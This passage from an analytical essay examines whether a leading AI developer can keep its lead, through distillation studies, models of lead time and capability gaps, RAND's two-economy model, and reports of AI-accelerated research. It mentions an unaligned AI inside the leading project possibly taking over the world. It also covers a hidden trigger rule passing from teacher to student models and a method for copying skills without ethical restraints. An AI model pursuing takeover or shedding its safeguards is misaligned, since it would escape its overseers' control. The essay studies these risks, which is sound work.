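Someone who steals a model's weights gets whatever alignment the leader put into them, but not the safeguards around the model, such as software that detects dangerous requests or staff who close suspicious accounts. The thief can also retrain the model to remove unwanted behaviour. If Herd is right that the first very capable systems will mostly follow instructions, the thief may not need to retrain the model, because it will follow the thief's instructions as readily as the leader's.

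The results of distillation are less predictable. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but its account of the three laboratories includes no test of this. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested what a student model inherits, mostly with much smaller models.

Research on subliminal learning, first published in 2025, found that a student model can pick up its teacher's traits from unrelated data, such as a favourite animal from lists of numbers. Most of that work used a teacher and student built on the same or closely matched models, but a company copying a rival's closed model usually doesn't have a matching model. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested whether dispositions also pass to students built on different models from the teacher.

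Tang and Yen trained one version of a teacher model to accept risks of harm to people and another to avoid them. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, none of which concerned safety, and student models learned only from the correct answers. The students then faced simulated management decisions in which meeting a goal might hurt someone. One student, a smaller model from the teacher's family, avoided the harmful choice 59% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, but only 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For a student from a different family, the figures were 52% and 28%.

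This is somewhat encouraging for the incumbency argument, because a follower that wanted only coding or reasoning skill might also pick up some of a careful leader's caution. But the effect was weaker with a second family of teachers, and almost absent in one of their students. Even where the effect was strong, it didn't consistently change how often students refused harmful requests. The more cautious students also gave up more of their goals when only property was at risk, so they may have learned general caution more than good judgement.

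Behaviour that appears only in rare situations seems harder to copy. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teacher models with a hidden rule to refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared. The teachers followed the rule almost perfectly, but student models that learned from their written answers inherited little of it. Students that could learn from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word inherited substantially more, but a rival with ordinary access to a closed model usually sees only the text. Although an artificial trigger isn't the same as a moral commitment, a refusal to help attack a power grid would also rarely show up in answers to coding questions, and containment would depend on this sort of behaviour.

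Learning from a teacher can also damage a student's existing alignment. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students that learned from harmless tasks became more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller when a developer retrains a whole model.

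Other results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled models, which learned to reason from a stronger teacher, with ordinary instruction-following models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotypes 10.5% of the time, against 4.9% for the ordinary ones. But they protected private information better. Under one kind of attack, they leaked it about 50% of the time, against 97% for the ordinary models.

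A developer may also be able to choose which traits to copy. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) presents methods that preserve the usual gain in skill while greatly reducing the transfer of an unwanted trait. The researchers hope to extract useful abilities from a misaligned teacher model without its misalignment. They used a preference for an animal as a stand-in for misalignment, so nobody yet knows how well the methods would work on more serious traits. If they work, a careless or malicious follower might use them to copy a leading model's skills while leaving out its ethical restraints.

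Together, the experiments suggest that skill passes to a student more reliably than alignment does. A follower that cares about safety can do its own alignment training, as Chinese and American developers already do to varying degrees, but this may not undo everything it copied. When Tang and Yen gave their students further training to avoid harm, those that had learned from the harm-accepting teacher improved but still avoided harm less often than students of an ordinary teacher. If several companies distil from one leading model with a flaw that nobody has noticed, their systems may share the flaw, and none of the companies would be well placed to catch it in the others' systems.

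## Why a lead in months and a lead in capability move differently

Theft and imitation shorten a lead by giving the follower something the leader already has. A lead in months can also shrink without either, because everyone has started to work faster. Kokotajlo overlooked this in 2019 when he argued that a short lead in AI could be decisive. He later corrected the mistake by distinguishing lead time from the capability gap, which can move in opposite directions in the same race.

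### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo began with a forecast of Christiano's, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted the forecast but argued, against Christiano's doubts, that a single AI project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage:

1. In the industrial age, a power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world.
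2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as much advantage as 30 years did then.
3. Technology projects quite often lead by that much.
4. An AI project could keep such a lead for several years by hoarding its discoveries.

He put the chance at 30% or more that one project, or one AI system, would become able to take over the world in this way. He didn't expect its owners to do so, but he worried that an unaligned AI inside the leading project might. He hoped that a project with aligned AI would help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects, which is close to what containment means in the incumbency argument.

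Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument in *Situational Awareness*, using the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

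Kokotajlo had little evidence that leads of three years or more are common. In *How common is it for one entity to have a 3+ year technological lead on its nearest competitor?*, he asked readers for examples of companies or academic projects with such a lead, excluding niches where nobody else wanted to compete. He later said he still believed shorter leads were reasonably common but had not investigated this in detail.

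He gave more attention to hoarding. He argued that a leader can pull away without out-inventing the rest of the world combined, because it can use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own secret ones. He was replying to critics who had told him that no single project could invent enough to do so. Suppose the world publishes 90 useful ideas a year, the leader finds ten more and keeps them secret, and the follower finds eight and does the same. The leader gains 100 ideas and the follower 98. The gap grows by two ideas a year, even though the leader makes fewer than a tenth of the discoveries.

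A project that hoards its discoveries has to protect them from spies and still raise enough money. Kokotajlo argued that people would leak secrets at roughly the usual rate even while research ran up to 100 times faster. He also thought investors would fund a project that sold little, just as Google's parent company was then covering losses of about a billion dollars a year at DeepMind. The funding argument is less convincing in an economy growing as fast as he assumed, because a project that sold nothing would soon have far less to spend than rivals that sold their technology.

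His arithmetic also contains a slip, or at least an unstated assumption. In his scenario, leaks cut the lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-age progress. But at his original range of 10 to 100 times the industrial-age pace, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. His figures require a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. At the slow end of his original range, the leader would be only 5 years ahead, far short of the 30 he considered decisive.

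### Two projects that share nothing

The larger mistake was in the claim that a project could hold its lead. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, explains that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. The simplest way to separate them is to imagine two identical projects that keep every idea secret.

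Let the follower start *T* months after the leader and make the same discoveries in the same order. Its ability at any moment is then whatever the leader's was *T* months earlier:

*F*(*t*) = *L*(*t* − *T*).

The follower always needs *T* months to reach the leader's current level, however fast both are moving. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

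The distance corresponds to the capability gap. Expressed as a ratio, the gap is however much the leader has grown in the last *T* months. If ability doubles every *d* months, that is

*L*(*t*) / *F*(*t*) = 2^(*T*/*d*).

With a three-month lead and a six-month doubling time, the leader is about 1.4 (2^0.5) times as capable as the follower. If the doubling time falls to one month and stays there for three months, the ratio rises to 8 (2^3).

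| Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to a follower three months behind |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

The ratio between a leader and a follower grows only when growth speeds up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes this point about national economies. If one economy is eight times as large as another and both grow at the same steady percentage rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. The absolute difference keeps growing, so a plot of it will show the leader pulling away even though the ratio hasn't changed.

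AI progress has sped up by at least one measure. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks, in human expert hours, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in METR's original data. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the more recent rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. If a follower were four months behind, roughly the lag of open-weight models on public tests, the leader's task length would be 1.5 times the follower's at the older rate and 2.2 times at the newer one.

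These ratios compare task lengths, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful or twice as dangerous. Models are also nearing the limit of what the current tests can measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its results above 16 hours are unreliable, so the tests are a poor guide to whether the doubling time is still falling.

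Some forecasters expect far larger ratios. Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, discussed one such case under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* in 2025. They assumed the very rapid progress of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo had helped write. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead would then amount to about a million times as much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. Effective compute would have to double about every nine days. Nobody has observed growth this fast, but the example shows how an ordinary lead in months could be an enormous lead in capability.

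In the same model, a large gap can disappear without the follower doing anything new. If the leader's progress levels off, the follower reaches the same plateau *T* months later and the ratio falls back to 1. Davidson raised this possibility for Germany, which might be hopelessly behind during the fastest period of progress but have almost equally good AI soon after it ended. How much the leader could do in the meantime would depend on how long it takes to build factories and weapons.

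Lead time stays fixed only if both projects speed up when they reach the same level of capability. If a leader three months ahead doubles its pace while the follower's stays the same, then after six months the leader has made 12 months of progress at the old pace and the follower has made six. The lead has grown from three months to nine.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is some evidence that companies can sharply accelerate AI R&D. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the result as roughly twice the company's previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. But METR assessed only one company, so the result can't show that Anthropic's rivals didn't speed up too.

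### A pool of public ideas

Real projects share many ideas through papers, products and people who change jobs, so Kokotajlo's corrected model adds a pool of public ideas that every project can use. He supposes that the leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from the pool. In the car analogy, the pool is a wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration.

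Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, mostly from the pool. If all ideas are equally useful, the follower needs three years to reach the leader's current level. If AI then makes everyone's research ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years, even though no secrets have leaked and the leader is still 300 ideas ahead.

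To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. It would struggle to accumulate that many, since its rival also gets nine out of every ten ideas the leader acquires. In the earlier example, the leader gained 100 ideas a year and the follower 98, so a year of successful hoarding put the leader ahead by about a week, the time the follower needed to find two more ideas. Kokotajlo concludes that holding a three-year lead through a tenfold speed-up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

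A larger private share changes the result. Let *p* be the fraction of the leader's ideas that are secret, and suppose the follower has all the public ideas and no secrets of its own. The follower then has 1 − *p* times as many ideas as the leader, so the capability ratio is 1/(1 − *p*). If everyone's stock of ideas doubles every *d* months, the follower's catch-up time is

*T* = *d* × log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

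| Private share of the leader's ideas | Capability ratio | Lead time if ideas double every 12 months | Lead time if ideas double every 1.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 months | 0.2 months |
| 30% | 1.4 | 6.2 months | 0.6 months |
| 50% | 2 | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| 90% | 10 | 40 months | 4 months |

A leader that starts with a larger stock of private ideas will gradually approach these figures as new ideas outnumber the old ones. The tenfold speed-up divides every lead time by ten but doesn't change the ratios. A leader with a 10% private share could keep its 1.8-month lead only by raising that share to about 65%.

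The model is crude because it treats ideas as interchangeable, although some are worth thousands of others, and leaves out the chance that the follower will rediscover the leader's secrets. Readers of Kokotajlo's review also pointed out that later ideas in a field are usually harder to find than early ones. The leader would reach the hard ideas first and slow down while the follower was still finding easy ones, which would shorten the lead further.

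Measurements of open-weight models don't show whether AI development is more like the two secretive projects or the shared pool. If nearly all ideas were public, the open models' lag in months should have roughly halved as the pace of progress doubled. The lag fell sharply after 2024 on the index that yaroslavvb uses, but Epoch AI's average hardly changed, which is closer to what secrecy would produce. Open developers also grew richer and more numerous over those years, so even a clear trend would be hard to attribute to shared ideas.

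### How much a leading company keeps to itself

Kokotajlo guessed that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of several years of rapid progress. The model only modestly supports this guess. If the other 70% is public, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as a follower with no secrets. If every company hoards and the second-largest does 10% of the research, the leader has three times as many ideas as that rival. Other companies' secrecy helps the leader in this case because its rivals can't learn from one another.

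Kokotajlo was imagining a company, probably one already controlled by its own AI systems, gaining power over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". His 30% is a judgement about how vulnerable governments are to that sort of influence, and the model doesn't include governments. He wasn't imagining the company defeating a national army, which an advantage of three to one would not let it do.

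The private share could also rise by itself if research speeds up more than leaks do. In the 2025 discussion, Kokotajlo argued that if one country's progress were 100 times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere would still take about as long as they do now to dissect a new product and learn how to make it, and the product would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson objected that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues. But they had different followers in mind. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might be almost 100 times faster for countries with equally good AI, and Davidson agreed that a follower with much worse AI might well be too slow. So a small lead could last if the follower's AI is too weak to copy quickly, but two leading companies a few weeks apart should expect copying between them to speed up almost as much as research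 does.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to measure what companies keep to themselves. It compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separates the effects of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train each model), industry-wide efficiency gains, and lasting differences between developers.

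For small, efficient models, private techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to the gains. That suggests a private share near one half, far above the 10% in Kokotajlo's example. But for the best models, 80 to 90% of performance came from compute. The compute used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

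The model of public and private ideas therefore leaves out chips, which may have mattered most. A leader with more of them could stay ahead even if it had no secrets.

The study also gives reason to doubt that the companies with the best secret techniques have the most capable models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times, yet the best-scoring model at the end of the period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Their method assumes that each company's advantage stays constant. If a company discovered a technique halfway through the period, the method would attribute part of the gain to individual later models instead of to the company, so the study may understate the advantage companies got from secret techniques.

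Aschenbrenner gives ideas more weight. He thinks better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and in 2024 he expected the American lead in them within a few years to be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as large, unless China stole the algorithms. Companies act as if their secrets are valuable. The published assessment omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a clear recent case of the hoarding Kokotajlo described, though information a company guards may turn out to be worth little.

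### Whether power depends on months or on capability

One reader of the 2021 review asked whether the ability to dominate others should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that power came from lead time, but that less lead time was needed as progress sped up. He suspected that a better model would tie power directly to ideas.

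Suppose a decisive advantage takes 3,000 secret ideas, and research produces 100 ideas a year. The requirement is then 30 years of research, and a leader with 300 secret ideas has a three-year lead, a tenth of what it needs. If research speeds up tenfold, the requirement falls to three years and the lead to 0.3 years, so the leader still has a tenth of what it needs. The original argument seemed to work because Kokotajlo reduced the requirement to three years but left the lead at three years.

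Kokotajlo came to see shrinking lead time as a strong automatic force against a decisive advantage. If power depends on ideas, that view overcorrects. The shrinkage cancels the boost he had expected from faster progress, but it doesn't make the leader weaker than before.

A little historical evidence supports the view that power depends on the capability gap. Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that a 30-year lead was not enough for world domination during most of history, when technology changed slowly, but became enough after the Industrial Revolution. A ten-year lead may have been enough at sea, since he says that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. But these are impressions of a few cases. He said that data showing the number of years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in the rate of new ideas would strongly confirm the view, but he had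 none.

Past contests can't easily separate a lead in time from a lead in capability, because the pace of technology seldom changed much during any one of them. A country with a longer lead in years usually had a larger lead in capability too. Comparing contests from different centuries separates the two measures, but the weapons, the aims and the kind of state involved also change. Comparisons between wars close together in time can mislead too. When the United States invaded Afghanistan ten years after the Gulf War, most of the serious weapons there were left over from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States had a technological lead at least comparable to its lead in the Gulf War, yet it failed to win.

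Some uses of a lead clearly depend on its length in months. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to spend part of its lead on safety, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of very rapid progress, and he warns that a two-month lead would leave no margin. In the model of two secretive projects, if the leader is three months ahead and stops for three months, the follower catches up, whether the leader was 1.4 times or eight times as capable when it stopped.

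Containment also depends on what the follower can do in absolute terms. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, one speaker observes that followers who train on a leader's outputs may stay six to nine months behind and still become a concern once they pass certain thresholds. If a system can help someone make a biological weapon once it reaches a certain level of ability, a follower three months behind will reach that level three months after the leader. An eightfold advantage may help the leader invent a defence in that time, but people will still have only three months to manufacture and distribute it.

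## When self-improvement makes a gap grow

A three-month lead stays at three months if both developers speed up at the same stage of their work. Recursive self-improvement could lengthen the lead if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research and the follower has nothing comparable. Long before AI could do any research, people were arguing about whether one project could increase its lead in this way.

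### One project or many

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project, perhaps a small one, might build a system that could improve its own design, and that within weeks or even hours the system might be able to take over the world. Hanson was willing to suppose that machines would become far more intelligent than people, but he expected the gains to spread across many developers.

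Hanson argued from economic history. Better tools already help people make better tools, yet no firm or city has used this feedback loop to leave everyone else behind. Most innovations are small, come from many places and spread through trade and imitation. A team that tried to invent everything itself would fall behind teams that bought and copied one another's work.

Yudkowsky answered that this history contains no case of a mind redesigning itself. Scientists in 1900 had much better instruments than scientists in 1600, but their brains were the same. An AI that redesigns itself improves the researcher as well as the tools. Yudkowsky also thought that steady growth would require finely balanced returns to self-improvement, so progress would more likely stall or accelerate sharply.

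Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about both whether the loop would accelerate and whether its gains would stay inside one project. An accelerating loop need not give any developer a lead if they all share the results. The evidence so far is mixed. Today's AI came from published methods, huge quantities of human writing and expensive data centres, which is closer to what Hanson described than to a small team with a few brilliant insights. But AI now does part of the research on its successors, and nothing in the economies Hanson reasoned from did that.

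A post on the economics site Econlib took Hanson's side, partly because we learn more about the world from observation than from imagination. An AI system may have to wait for the results of experiments, however clever it is. This is also the main objection to newer, more careful versions of Yudkowsky's argument.

### Diminishing returns and the need for chips

Self-improvement accelerates only if better AI adds research capacity faster than the remaining ideas become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much work out of the same chips, so if AI does all the research, it also doubles the rate at which research gets done. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

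2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. The dividing line is *r* = 1. The table starts each case with a doubling that takes six months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

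The same number, *r*, determines whether a gap in capability grows. Suppose the follower starts three months after the leader and goes through the same process. Eighteen months after starting, the leader is 4.9 times as capable as the follower if *r* is 2, 1.4 times if *r* is 1, and 1.1 times if *r* is 0.5. Self-improvement with strongly diminishing returns therefore helps the follower catch up in capability.

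Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms in the past. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that *r* could be above 1. If *r* is only slightly above 1, acceleration stays gentle for a long time, so their conclusion does not by itself imply rapid acceleration.

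The usual objection is that AI research needs chips as well as researchers. Improving an algorithm often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power, and training a new system from scratch takes months. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of the product of labour and chips. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce multiplies research effort by only about 1.4. The loop would then accelerate only if *r* were above 2.

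Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If the company's software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on its existing chips. Research effort does double, then, and the dividing line goes back to 1. The same efficiency gains could also shorten training runs.

This is a good reply if small experiments are informative enough. But some techniques work in small models and fail in large ones, so a company may still have to test new techniques at close to full scale. It may also use its efficiency gains to train a larger model instead of training the next one sooner. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explains most of the performance of the best models, which is another reason to doubt the reply, although their finding comes from years when people did nearly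 all the research.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two possible loops besides the software one, in which AI improves the design of chips and increases the number that factories produce. These could keep progress accelerating after the software loop had stalled, but they would probably be slower because factories have to be built.

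### RAND's model of two economies

Fast self-improvement at one company doesn't by itself show that a rival will stay behind. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for RAND to weigh self-improvement against imitation, investment and hardware shortages. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any job a person can.

The model follows three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, Δ*x*, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, Δ*z*, is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap, Δ*h*, is the difference in the hardware they have for running it. All three are differences in logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are level and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. In slightly simplified notation, they change as follows:

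- Rate of change of Δ*x* = *φ* + *λ*₁Δ*x* + *β* × min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)
- Rate of change of Δ*z* = *ξ* + *ρ*Δ*x* + *λ*₂Δ*z* − *τ* × max(0, Δ*z* − Δ*h*)
- Rate of change of Δ*h* = *ψ* + *μ*Δ*y* + *λ*₃Δ*h*

The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* represent the leader's head start. They apply for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade, after which the outcome depends on the feedback.

In the first equation, the technology gap feeds back on itself through *λ*₁ and also grows as the leader learns from using its AI (*β*). The leader learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so the equation uses the smaller of the two gaps. In the second, better technology encourages wider use (*ρ*), but a hardware shortage limits that use (*τ*). In the third, Δ*y* is the income gap, and the richer bloc spends some of its extra income on hardware (*μ*). Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as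 buildings and machines.

The most important term is *λ*₁. When it is negative, knowledge leaks to the follower, which catches up. At −0.14, for example, the technology gap would halve in about five years without other influences. When *λ*₁ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can, and the gap widens. The gap is a logarithm, so doubling it squares the leader's advantage. A twofold advantage becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold. At 0.5, the highest value in the model, each doubling of the gap would take 1.4 years.

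Sytsma derived this maximum from estimates of how fast AI software improves. Its efficiency doubles about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. In Eth and Davidson's scenarios, automation makes this three to six times as fast, and Sytsma used four. The calculation then assumes that only the leader automates its research, that half of software progress affects the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives imitation:

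0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53.

Sytsma rounded this down to 0.5. The lowest value, −0.30, comes from studies of how quickly the results of ordinary research lose their value.

Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. Depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted, the gaps eventually closed in 20 to 24% of runs. In 39 to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to get that far ahead in 20 years. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed.

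In the remaining runs, the gap was growing, but slowly. After 20 years, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower. By RAND's definition, these runs still count as cases of decisive economic advantage because the gap was growing by itself, but few people would say the follower had been beaten.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive *λ*₁. In nearly all the others, the leader widened the gap by spending its extra income on hardware, which allowed wider use, more learning and more income. Only two runs reached a hundredfold gap mainly because using AI improved the technology and better technology encouraged more use. Sytsma's summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it.

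Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop the leader after the income gap had reached five to one. The most effective response was "full-stack denial", which combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures to limit the leader's new infrastructure. At its strongest, it prevented 92.8% of hundredfold gaps when *λ*₁ was negative but only 11.5% when it was positive. A milder strategy, keeping the leader's AI out of other markets, prevented at most 19.3% and 0.8% in those two cases. Acting earlier helped, but even then strong denial prevented only about a quarter of the gaps driven by self-reinforcing technology.

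### What the shares depend on

Sytsma chose the parameter ranges to explore many possibilities, not to reflect how likely each one is, so these results don't mean that an AI leader has a 39 to 62% chance of coming to dominate the world economy. Every value of *λ*₁ from −0.30 to 0.50 was equally likely to be selected. Positive values make up 62.5% of that range (0.50/0.80), so technology was self-reinforcing from the start in more than 60% of runs. In the model's equations, any positive value eventually makes the gaps diverge.

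Sytsma's counts also show how much this choice matters. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive *λ*₁, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. The next table gives the overall share that would reach that gap under other assumptions about how likely self-reinforcement is, if the rest of the model stayed the same.

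| Probability that *λ*₁ is positive | Share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (as in the model) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

Someone who thinks, as Hanson did, that AI research will mostly spread could therefore accept every equation in the model and still put the chance of a hundredfold gap near one in eight. The contrast between 78% and 5% is much more informative than the overall share. Within the model, the outcome depends most on whether better AI helps the leader improve faster than the follower.

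The derivation of the 0.5 maximum also has a problem. It calculates how much the technology gap should grow each year, but the model multiplies that number by the existing gap to get the yearly growth. Suppose the leader's technology starts out twice as good and nothing else affects the gap. If the gap grows by 0.5 a year, the leader is about 24 times ahead after five years. If it grows by 0.5 times its current size each year, as in the model, the leader is about 4,600 times ahead. Growth of a fixed 0.5 a year would still put the leader 100 times ahead in under eight years, but at 0.1 a year that would take about 39. The model therefore probably makes small amounts of self-reinforcement look more decisive than they would be.

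Another reason denial performs poorly is how Sytsma set up the test. Strong denial lowers *λ*₁ by 0.06, while the positive values of *λ*₁ average 0.25. In most of these runs, *λ*₁ is still positive after the follower acts, so the gap keeps widening. A policy that cut off most of the leader's chips might do more.

Some omissions make dominance look easier than it would be. With only two blocs, nobody can form a coalition or share technology with the follower, the ways Christiano expected others to contain a leader. Sytsma also notes that followers might try harder as they fall further behind, in which case the gap would become very large but then stop growing.

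The model leaves out misalignment, which is its most serious omission for the incumbency argument. It assumes that AI does what its operators intend and stays under their control. It describes rival economies, but an economy a hundredth of the leader's size may still contain a laboratory that builds a dangerous system. If the leader's own AI were unaligned, the feedback would increase the power of a system that its owners couldn't control.

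### Acceleration inside the laboratories

We can't get a value for the feedback term from any historical case, but the leading AI companies have begun to produce evidence about it. The best so far is METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

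The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Another possibility is that Anthropic really has sped up more than its rivals.

A single good invention can speed up AI progress for a while without any self-improvement feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

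If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more, because progress comes from more computing power as well as better software (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If the two used to contribute equally and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

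Better software requires both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments hasn't changed, tripling the rate of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range becomes four to nine times as much labour, and she raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

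Kwa (2026), also at METR, studied the question using code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumes that the quality of each line of code hasn't changed, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

These estimates suggest that the objection about chips has merit. On Cotra's figures, a tenfold increase in research labour only doubles the pace of progress, and keeping up even that pace takes more and more help from AI as ideas become harder to find. But the shortage of chips hasn't prevented acceleration, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. Outsiders can't check that conclusion properly because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks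 from the published version, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's internal models make it hard to maintain that the pace has not changed apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at released models could see it that way. The size of the speed-up also surprised some well-informed people, including the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

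In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous to Claude. Mowshowitz quotes a projection from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such projections are fragile because companies tend to automate the easiest work first.

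Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. The company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Cotra thinks the observed doubling had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

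Google DeepMind has given a different account of its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company saw no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, but DeepMind attributed its gains to more computing power and organisational investment.

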